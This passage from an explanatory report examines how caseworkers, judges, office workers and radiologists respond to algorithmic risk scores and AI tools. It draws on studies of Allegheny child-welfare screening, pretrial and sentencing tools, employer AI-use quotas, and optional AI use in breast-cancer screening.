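They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Over most of the range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They did somewhat better at the top, where they investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those the software had labelled by mistake. Some investigations that followed a mistaken label may have been justified, since a family can fall just short of the threshold and still need help.

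A screener can notice that a score is too low if the caller describes something alarming or the databases show an earlier case. A high score with no obvious cause may be harder to reject, because the model might have picked up something she missed. Screeners also needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a labelled report, but not to investigate a family with a low score.

Among families who should have had the label, screeners investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed removal rank was more than 12 points too low. Yet the share of such families investigated had risen by 13 percentage points when the tool arrived. Perhaps its arrival led screeners to read the records more carefully, but the study could not test this.

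Allegheny's screeners were also well placed to catch errors, because they could see the original records and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well. The study may also overstate the screeners' skill, because a few of the recalculated scores reflected changes made to the records after the call, such as a different adult being named as the perpetrator.

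### Why caseworkers set scores aside

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions at the Douglas County Department of Human Services. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm put too much weight on the past or on particular risk factors and had no information about the family's present situation. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but they did not object to algorithms on principle.

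These arguments may be good reasons or excuses. If a mother has been sober for three years and the database still counts her old arrests, a caseworker is right to give the past less weight. But a caseworker who simply likes the mother could make the same argument without any new information, so a written reason is weak evidence that an override was sound.

When workers depart from a score, they can also change how the tool affects different racial groups. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study of Allegheny by Cheng, Kawakami and colleagues, which found that workers' overrides reduced the racial disparity the tool alone would have produced. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, screeners referred a slightly smaller share of Black children for investigation after the tool arrived, and a slightly larger share of white children. A smaller gap could reflect better decisions, but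 it could also result from missing more Black children who need help.

Caseworkers may benefit from a score even if they seldom follow it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when workers had access to an algorithm's predictions. Access also prevented two-thirds of the most extreme cases of harm (the top 1% on the study's index). One possible explanation is that an unexpected score makes caseworkers look again at a case they would otherwise have settled quickly.

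Allegheny County replaced the first version of its tool in December 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists changes to the outcomes the tool predicts, the data it uses, the modelling and the policy attached to its scores. What happened with the faulty scores may therefore not apply to the later version. In late October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use and said that it estimates a child's likelihood of harm within two years.

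The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in 2024 that its model estimates the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is an imperfect measure of harm, because some harm never comes to light and judges differ over when to remove a child. A screener who disagrees with the score may therefore be right about the danger to the child even if she is wrong about what a court will do.

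### Bail judges who went back to their old habits

Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release people before trial. In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the overall increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

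The effect faded much faster in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that bonds requiring no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

A judge can obey a rule that requires her to see a risk score and still decide as she would have without it. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* notes that most places with pretrial tools present the recommendations as advice, that judges often ignore them, and that the tools have therefore done little to reduce money bail or detention.

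Judges may pay more attention to the recommendation than to the risk estimate behind it. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky changed the system's recommendations to judges but not its predictions, and the new recommendations alone affected bail decisions. A deployer may therefore be steering decisions through the label it attaches to a score, even if it describes the score as mere information.

A judge's agreement with a tool does not show that the judge used it. In New York City, Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. In 88% of cases, the assessment recommended release on a simple promise to return to court. A judge who released everybody on that basis without reading the assessment would have agreed with it 88% of the time.

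A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing similar cases with and without the score. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one for two and a half years with the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses nine factors from a defendant's history to score the risks of a new crime and of a missed court date, and it flags a raised risk of violence. The court received it for a random half of eligible defendants (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). In preliminary data, the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

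A score can determine the outcome for some people even if its average effect is small. The Associated Press (2019) attended a Dane County hearing for a man who was accused of assaulting a woman and had missed a court date. The court official considered it "a close call", followed the assessment and released him without cash bail. If officials use a score only in close cases, it will change few decisions, and those will be the ones they were least sure about.

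Judges' uneven use of a tool can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence from Kentucky that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. This could increase the state's racial gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, because a larger share of white defendants would benefit from release recommendations. But judges were also more likely to override a low or moderate rating when the defendant was Black, and training judges in all counties to follow the recommendations equally often would not remove that difference.

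### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac used Virginia's detailed records of felony sentences to study how judges there responded to a risk score. In July 2002 the state introduced a checklist to predict whether people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences would be convicted of another felony within three years. It applied to those for whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. The state wanted judges to consider diversion, meaning probation or another lighter punishment, for the quarter with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the front page of the judge's worksheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score was on a later page.

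Judges could ignore the tick without explaining why. Virginia requires judges to justify in writing a sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only added diversion to the options within them, so a judge who chose jail was still following the guidelines.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the tick by comparing people just below the cut-off with people just above it. A point or so on the checklist makes almost no difference to someone's risk, so a sudden change in sentences at the cut-off probably comes from the tick. People just above the cut-off, who had no tick, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The tick influenced judges, but they diverted only 44% of the people who had one.

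Stevenson and Doleac then compared changes in sentencing for eligible defendants with changes for people the checklist didn't cover. The checklist did not reduce incarceration among nonviolent offenders. Judges became more lenient with low-risk defendants and harsher with the rest, although the policy called only for leniency. If this had kept more of the likely reoffenders in prison, new crimes should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a decline. Their main estimate was that the share of people convicted of another felony within three years rose by about one percentage point.

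Judges' treatment of young people helps to explain this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, compared with 9 points for five or more previous terms in jail or prison as an adult. But many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23.

The checklist still raised young defendants' likelihood of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study (2024), they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A judge who was lenient with a 20-year-old may have predicted his risk accurately and decided that other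 considerations mattered more.

Across the state, there was no evidence that the checklist widened the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. But among the judges who responded most to the checklist, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white.

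Judges used the checklist less over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted between 45% and 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years, but only between 35% and 40% later. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half always or almost always considered the results, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience.

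That judge had a point about prediction. Scores explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, and a more sophisticated model the researchers built did no better. The checklist did sort people by risk, since the tenth of defendants with the highest scores reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth with the lowest. But judges may have found that it added little to the criminal record they already had.

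Even a compulsory score can be displayed only if someone fills in the checklist, and only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible received a score. This was partly because the researchers' definition of eligibility was slightly too broad, but courts also skipped the checklist in some cases, especially when a prosecutor had already agreed a sentence with the defence.

### How to tell whether an override was right

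An official's decision often determines whether anyone learns if it was correct. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. If a screener rejects a report, no social worker visits the family. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 reports carry Allegheny's mandatory label. Screeners investigate 66 and override the label for the other 34. Investigators find that 30 of the 66 families need services. The number in need among all 100 could be anywhere from 30, if every override was right, to 64, if every override was wrong. About 15 of the 34 families would need services if they were just like the 66, but screeners picked them out for a reason. If the reason was sound, fewer than 15 need services, and if it was prejudice or haste, the number could be 15 or more. The records of the investigated families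 don't show which is the case.

One solution is to use an outcome that is recorded whatever the official decides. *Better Together?* uses hospital admissions, which include injured children whether or not a screener sent an investigator. If an experiment shows scores to only some workers, researchers can use such records to test whether showing scores improves outcomes. The records cannot show whether a particular override was right, and they exclude harm that never brings a child to hospital.

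Another method uses differences between officials. Suppose a court assigns defendants to two judges at random. The lenient judge releases 80 of every 100, and police rearrest 16 of them. The strict judge releases 60, and police rearrest nine. The two groups of defendants are alike, so the 20 extra people whom the lenient judge releases account for about seven extra arrests:

rearrest rate of the extra releases = (16 − 9) / (80 − 60) = 35%

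If the tool rated these people as low risk and the strict judge overrode it, her caution was more reasonable than the ratings suggest. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, and it gives no information about the 20 defendants whom even the lenient judge keeps in jail.

Researchers can also test whether officials' departures from a score reflect information about risk that the score lacked. Allegheny's faulty scores allowed such a test because the correct score existed for every family, including those nobody investigated. The correct score was a better prediction than the faulty one, but a screener could still be right to reject it. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction of reoffending and found no sign that it explained when judges departed from the checklist. Those judges may have used information missing from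 both predictions, such as how a defendant behaved in court, but the clearest pattern in their decisions was leniency towards young people, women and the unemployed.

Researchers can look for bias by comparing decisions about people with the same score and similar cases. Virginia judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert high-scoring Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. A judge might have had legitimate reasons in any one case, but a persistent difference needs an explanation. This comparison can miss bias in the score itself. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same behaviour, a Black and a white defendant with equal scores may not pose equal risks.

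To check its predictions, a child welfare agency could also send a random sample of screened-out reports to a second screener who has not seen the score, and offer a visit to some of the families. Courts don't have this option, because they cannot jail people at random. In both settings, the deployer also has to decide what it wants officials to achieve. If Virginia wants judges to be lenient with young defendants, for example, it should not count every departure from the checklist as an error.

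### Whether political exposure makes judges cautious

If a judge releases someone dangerous, the case may make the news, but nobody can prove that a person she kept in jail would have been safe to release. This lack of evidence, which also makes overrides hard to assess, gives judges a reason to be cautious. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed mentioned this imbalance. A low risk score might reduce it, since a judge could cite the score if a release went wrong. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

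Their best evidence comes from a separate checklist for sex offenders that Virginia introduced in 2001. A high score raised the maximum sentence within the guidelines, and a low score changed nothing. Yet after the checklist was introduced, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Defendants just above the first cut-off still received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it, so judges must have become considerably more lenient with people who had low scores.

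This is hard to explain as judges learning that rapists were less dangerous than they had thought, because the checklist only ranked defendants and gave no probability of a new crime. Political protection is a plausible explanation, but a judge who sees no tick on the form may also conclude that the defendant is among the less dangerous and shorten his sentence for that reason alone. The estimate also rests on far fewer people than the results for nonviolent offenders, because sex offenders made up only 3% of felony cases.

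Virginia's legislature appoints judges for eight-year terms, so they depend on politicians, not voters, to keep their jobs. Elected judges may feel more pressure, and a low risk score may protect them less if an opponent's advertisement leaves it out. Stevenson and Doleac write that even a low score might not have saved Aaron Persky, a California judge whom voters recalled after he gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault.

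Judges' response to mistakes in official advice fits the idea of political protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland, where human errors sometimes produced the wrong sentencing recommendation. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. They may have welcomed official support for a shorter sentence, or thought that the correct recommendations were too severe.

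For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. A score can support a decision a judge already wants to make, but it can also expose her to blame. If she releases a defendant with a high score and he commits a crime, critics can say she ignored a warning, just as a patient's lawyer can say a radiologist dismissed an AI alert. A court that introduces scores to encourage release may therefore make judges more lenient with low-scoring defendants and more afraid to release high-scoring ones.

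## Employers that require or count AI use

Some office workers have to use AI a certain amount, whether or not their work calls for it, because their employer counts how often they use it. This goes further than requiring judges only to see a risk score.

### From compulsory training to dismissal

The mildest requirement is training, which leaves people free to decline the tool afterwards. According to the newsletter *Companies Are Starting to Enforce AI Use*, the consulting firm PwC makes every consultant complete a curriculum on AI and human skills.

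Quotas leave employees less choice about using AI. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some employers require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the article at length.

Other employers consider AI use when they assess performance. Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI* (2026) reported in February that Google had begun to count AI use in some software engineers' reviews and that Meta's new review system would do the same. At Amazon Web Services, managers had dashboards showing each engineer's AI use and considered it when deciding promotions.

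A few employers dismiss people who refuse to use AI. *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) describes the most drastic case.

### Why a usage count is a poor measure of value

A count of AI use doesn't show how useful the results were. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University told the Post, "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value." For example, a lawyer who finds the case she needs with one precise question uses few tokens, while a colleague who pastes in a 300-page file and gets a useless summary uses far more.

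People also change their behaviour when employers count their AI use. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were "tokenmaxxing", or using AI mainly to raise their usage figures. Some had set AI bots to work on useless tasks. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management*, reports that Amazon scrapped its internal tracking around the end of that month, and that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

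Counts of AI use can mislead even when employees don't deliberately inflate them. In *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Bansal (2026) interviewed an Amazon software developer who was expected to use the company's coding tool, Kiro. The developer said Kiro often produced flawed code that she had to correct or discard. The hours she spent on this could look like successful adoption on a dashboard.

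When asked how much AI has helped them, employees may not answer truthfully if they think they know which answer their manager wants. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees feel pressured to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped.

Some managers who wanted more AI use have disliked the results. Tangermann describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages after her staff flooded her with them. An employee may therefore have to use AI enough for her numbers on the dashboard to be acceptable, without her manager noticing it in her work.

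### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence on quotas comes from a large Chinese medical-device company. In March 2025 it gave its sales, research, technical and administrative staff an AI assistant that could search internal documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned anyone who fell short and imposed a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

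*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text and time of every query. After three months, at the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once. The quota was probably the main reason, since 31.2% started in April alone, but some employees would have tried the assistant anyway, and the company had no comparison group without a quota.

Many of those who did use it tried to use it only enough to meet the target. They also put this off until late in the month, when each of the last workdays had more than twice as many queries as a day in the first half.

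Headquarters halved the target in July after employees complained about the time it took. Some branches read the memo announcing the change as a new rule, and others read it as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched immediately, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
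| Active users who exceeded the target by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or unrelated to work | 31% | 18% |

The last row is only a rough measure of gaming. It counts exact repeats, some of which may be honest attempts to get a better answer, and leaves out pointless questions that sound like work, which may be the easiest way to fill a quota without getting caught.

Because branches switched at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, and 26 of those were repeated or unrelated to work. Useful queries fell by about three, which could be due to chance, since the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 12 to a rise of six. But employees who had previously submitted close to 200 queries made fewer work-related ones,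 so the higher target may have sustained some real use among them.

Sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see. These salespeople worked in only eight branches, and the true effect could be anywhere from 1% to 13%. The time saved is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because 26 useless queries at two minutes each take less than an hour a month. The end-of-month rush may have done more harm by taking salespeople away from customers when they were trying to close deals, but Gong and colleagues could not separate the possible causes.

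A quota for AI use could do more damage in a profession where the AI gives advice on cases than in sales, where a pointless question wastes only a few minutes. A doctor who is short of her quota may consult the tool about patients she already knows how to treat, and some of its answers will be wrong.

### What the Stanford research found

The Post's article relies heavily on research by Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College. According to the article, they found that requiring AI use may raise productivity in the short term, but employees later tend to feel devalued and lose interest, then look for ways to meet the requirement without thinking.

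Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes two studies. In the first, researchers interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Those who had to use AI said their work had lost its meaning and they were less motivated to learn new skills. Interviews like these are good evidence of how people felt, but they can't establish that a requirement made output rise and then fall.

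For the second study, the researchers spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm. The divisions were alike in size, practice area, pay and promotion structure, and both had the same tool for drafting contracts and nondisclosure agreements. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to draft faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more than those in the first, experimented with it 70% more, and began to use it for legal research and case analysis.

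The second division also received formal training, weekly lunches for sharing tips, question sessions with the vendor, mentoring on harder tasks and time set aside to explore the tool. Any of these could have increased use, regardless of what the manager said about boring tasks. With only two divisions, the difference could also come from the managers themselves. The comparison also doesn't test compulsion, because the divisions could decide for themselves how to use the tool. The 58% figure is a usage count, so the paralegals' move into legal research is better evidence that they found the tool valuable, though it doesn't show that their research was accurate.

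Later events at the firm suggest that a manager's message has little effect on its own. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Want staff to embrace AI at work?* (2026), Karunakaran says that other divisions copied the second manager's message and saw AI use rise, then fall. Those divisions still judged paralegals mostly by how many cases they got through, so a paralegal who spent an afternoon learning to do legal research would have looked less productive. He also says that where employers rewarded token counts, people checked their work less and passed on briefs with errors.

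Colleagues can also keep workers from taking on new tasks. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI at work*, Karunakaran describes a corporate law firm where paralegals used AI to draft contracts and then tried to take on research and client meetings. Junior attorneys saw this work as theirs and didn't want the paralegals in the room. A firm that promises paralegals more interesting work also has to decide what its junior attorneys will do.

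### Employees' say and managers' explanations

The American Job Quality Study, a survey by Gallup, the non-profit Jobs for the Future and two partners, covered more than 18,000 US workers in its 2025 edition. Gallup found that 37% had at least some influence over the adoption of new technology, while 71% thought that they and their co-workers should have it. Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) adds that 55% wanted more influence than they had, with little difference between people with and without degrees. The Post reports that more than half also wanted more influence in the 2026 edition.

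Employees also lack influence over matters other than technology. The Upjohn Institute's *Landmark study shows less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job* reports that 69% felt they had too little say over pay and benefits, and 48% over working conditions.

Among workers who had as much influence over technology as they wanted, 46% were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 28% of the others. Influence may not be the cause, since good employers may offer both influence and satisfying work. Surveys that link AI use to happier employees have the same problem. Jones (2026) points out in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that people who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already.

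Clear explanations from managers are associated with much more frequent AI use. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week than similar employees who did not. Trust in leadership had a much smaller independent association with frequent use. But frequent users who trusted their leaders reported larger productivity gains, and used AI more for learning and ideas than for routine tasks.

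Employees seem to judge whether a strategy is clear by how their managers behave. The best predictor of whether they found it clear was whether they received useful feedback, which suggests that a policy document is a poor substitute for a manager who can explain what the tool is for. Rogelberg cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline workers, in which 66% had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time AI saved them.

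Frequent AI use was associated with slightly more burnout (0.115 standard deviations) among employees who saw no clear strategy. The association was about a third as strong among those who did see one. These are only associations, and the influence could run the other way, since someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have noticed her employer's strategy. When Makridis followed the same people over time, the link between frequent use under a clear strategy and engagement at work became much weaker but did not disappear.

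### The employers' case for compulsion

Employers have reason to think that access to AI alone is not enough. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives describe people as a major obstacle to the gains they expected, though most of their companies had not worked out what to do after giving staff the tools.

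It can be hard to know how useful a tool is without trying it, and learning it takes time before it saves any. Suppose a caseworker needs six hours to learn to summarise files with AI, and then saves 20 minutes a week. She recovers the six hours after 18 weeks. If every week is busy, she may never find time to learn, even though she would save time overall within the year. An employer that requires her to use AI and gives her time to learn it could help her.

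People may also resist AI even when it works well. Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School, interviewed in *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026), argue that AI can threaten people's sense of what makes them good at their job. For example, a recruiter may keep her title while software draws up the shortlist and recommends whom to advance. People who feel threatened in this way may agree to use AI and then avoid it, which the researchers call "symbolic adoption". Narayandas thinks forcing them to use it often makes this worse, especially if the chief executive announces job cuts at the same time.

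Carrier Management (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which about a quarter of non-users with access to AI tools said they had used AI at work and not found it helpful. About two in ten did not feel prepared to use it well. Training might help the second group. People in the first group may be wrong or have outdated opinions, but some probably know their own work better than the person who set the quota for AI use.

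### A required trial or a lasting quota

The employers' argument supports requiring people to try a tool more than requiring them to keep using it. In a required trial, everyone would use the tool on a fixed number of tasks over a few weeks and then be free to stop. A hospital could use old cases with known outcomes, so doctors would see how often the tool was wrong without risk to patients. A doctor who declined to use it afterwards would be making an informed choice.

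A lasting quota for AI use gives people a reason to pretend that a tool suits their work after they have learned that it doesn't. The effect of pressure may also fade. In the software study behind UTAUT, other people's expectations affected employees' intentions to use the software only where use was compulsory, and only at first.

The Chinese company's experience doesn't settle the matter, because the company lowered its quota from 200 queries to 100 but never removed it. Employees whose use had not clustered near 200 made about as many queries as before, and more of those queries were about work. Some of these employees may have found good uses for the assistant, but they still had a quota to meet.

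To separate the effects of a required trial from those of a quota, an employer could give all its offices the same training and randomly assign each office to one of three arrangements: optional use, a six-week required trial followed by optional use, or a monthly quota. After six months, it could end the quota in half of the offices that had one.

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Trial offices and optional offices, after the trial has ended | Whether people who had to try the tool choose it more often |
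| Quota offices and trial offices, in the same months | What continued pressure adds to use and to the quality of work |
| Offices where the quota has ended and offices where it continues | How much of the use was only to meet the quota |

The employer would need to measure the quality of decisions as well as how often people used the tool. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of cases from every office, including cases handled without AI, without knowing which arrangement the office had. If the quota offices used the tool most but made no better decisions, the extra use would have wasted time. If people in the trial offices used it less but made better decisions, they had probably learned when not to use it.

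## Whether professionals consult AI in the cases where it helps

An organisation that makes AI use optional relies on its professionals to open the tool when it would improve their decisions. One of the largest studies of this choice is PRAIM, in which radiologists in Germany could choose whether to use an AI viewer for each breast-screening examination. Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

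### What the German viewer did

Two radiologists read a woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and may recall her for more tests.

The AI viewer put a "normal" tag on the 57% of examinations with very low suspicion scores. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination normal, the viewer's safety net alerted her and showed her where to look again. The AI gave her no advice on any other examinations.

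An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted a report from the AI viewer. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. This is an increase of 17.6%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 31%. Radiologists recalled women at about the same rate in both groups.

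### How a useless tool can look effective

When professionals choose which cases to use a tool for, those cases may differ from the rest in ways that affect the results. This selection bias can make a tool look very effective even if it doesn't help.

Suppose the doctors at a clinic see 10,000 patients and can open an AI tool that checks for a disease. They find the disease in 5% of high-risk patients and 0.5% of low-risk patients, whether or not they use the tool. But they open it for most of the high-risk patients and few of the others.

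| | Disease found when doctors opened the tool | Disease found when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 75 of 1,500 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Low-risk patients | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 35 of 7,000 (0.5%) |
| All patients | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) | 60 of 7,500 (0.8%) |

The doctors seem to find the disease four times as often with the tool. Comparing patients with the same risk shows that the tool has no effect, but the clinic can make this comparison only if it has recorded each patient's risk. If a doctor opens the tool because a patient looks unusually pale and doesn't record the paleness, nobody can correct for it later.

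### Adjusting for radiologists' habits

Some of the German radiologists did the reverse, using the AI viewer to get through the examinations tagged normal and their ordinary software for the rest. They did this because, for part of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at once, a feature that helps with suspicious cases. They also found it easier to discuss a case when everyone had marked the images in the same software. The researchers learned of the habit from radiologists' feedback during data collection and had to change their planned analysis.

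The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy examinations, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the other group. This could make the AI look less useful than it was. Before any adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other, a difference of only about 8%.

To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They could do this because the software had scored every examination, including those that radiologists read without it. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, a method called overlap weighting.

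For example, suppose two radiologists use the AI viewer for 90 of the 100 normal-tagged examinations they read together. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so both sets have a total weight of 9. Two radiologists who always use the viewer contribute nothing to the comparison, because they have no examinations without it.

The estimate stayed at 17.6% when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, and rose to 19.0% when they adjusted for individual radiologists instead of pairs. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, they found an effect of 0.8%, close to the zero they expected. But the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this test could have missed a moderate bias.

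The main adjustment also treats all examinations without a normal tag alike. If a radiologist glanced at the images and switched software because she saw something worrying, the AI group would lose likely cancers, and the adjustment couldn't correct for this. The true benefit could then be larger than the estimate.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily make women healthier. More than half of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 of these cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Researchers need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many women benefited and how many had treatment they didn't need. Some of the study's researchers work for Vara, which makes the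 viewer.

### What random assignment can and cannot show

Sweden's MASAI trial avoided selection bias by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's mammograms. Early results, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, showed 20% more cancers found with AI, with a margin of error from about zero to 50%. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

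Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI can improve screening. It does not show whether radiologists choose well when to use AI, because the trial gave them no such choice. A hospital could test this by offering a tool in a random sample of cases and leaving doctors free to open it or not. Suppose they open it in 40% of the cases where they can, and make the right decision in 84% of those offered cases and 82% of the others. If the offer makes no difference when they leave the tool closed, the gain in the cases where they open it is:

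gain per consultation = (84 − 82) / 0.40 = 5 percentage points

The hospital could show the tool's output automatically in a third set of cases. If doctors were right in 84% of those too, then choosing when to open the tool had already given them its full benefit, with fewer than half the consultations. If they were right in 88%, they had left the tool closed in many cases where it would have helped.

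### When radiologists gain from an AI prediction

To choose well, a doctor has to know when she needs help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested when AI predictions help radiologists. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, some with AI predictions and some without, and also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. The AI gave the probability of each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

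The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, but on average the estimates became no more accurate. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, did make them more accurate.

On average, the gains and losses from AI predictions cancelled out. The predictions helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were confident that a finding was absent. Predictions close to zero helped, while those in the middle of the range did harm.

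Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

Someone who combined independent evidence perfectly would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without it. If that evidence is independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to 50%. With the weights in the model, she raises it only to about 30%.

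Giving the AI too little weight would reduce the benefit but would not, by itself, make a radiologist perform worse than she does alone. The explanation for the harm that best fits the results is that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as entirely new evidence, even though it comes from the same X-ray and may rest on a shadow they have already considered. When the AI predicted a 20% to 60% chance of a finding, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

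Radiologists who opened the AI only when they were unsure might therefore keep much of the benefit and avoid some of the harm. But they can't know before opening it whether the AI's prediction will be uncertain too. The experiment also didn't test when radiologists would choose to consult the AI, because the researchers decided when to show its predictions. The AI model dates from 2019, and a better one might help more often.

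### Whether confidence is a good guide

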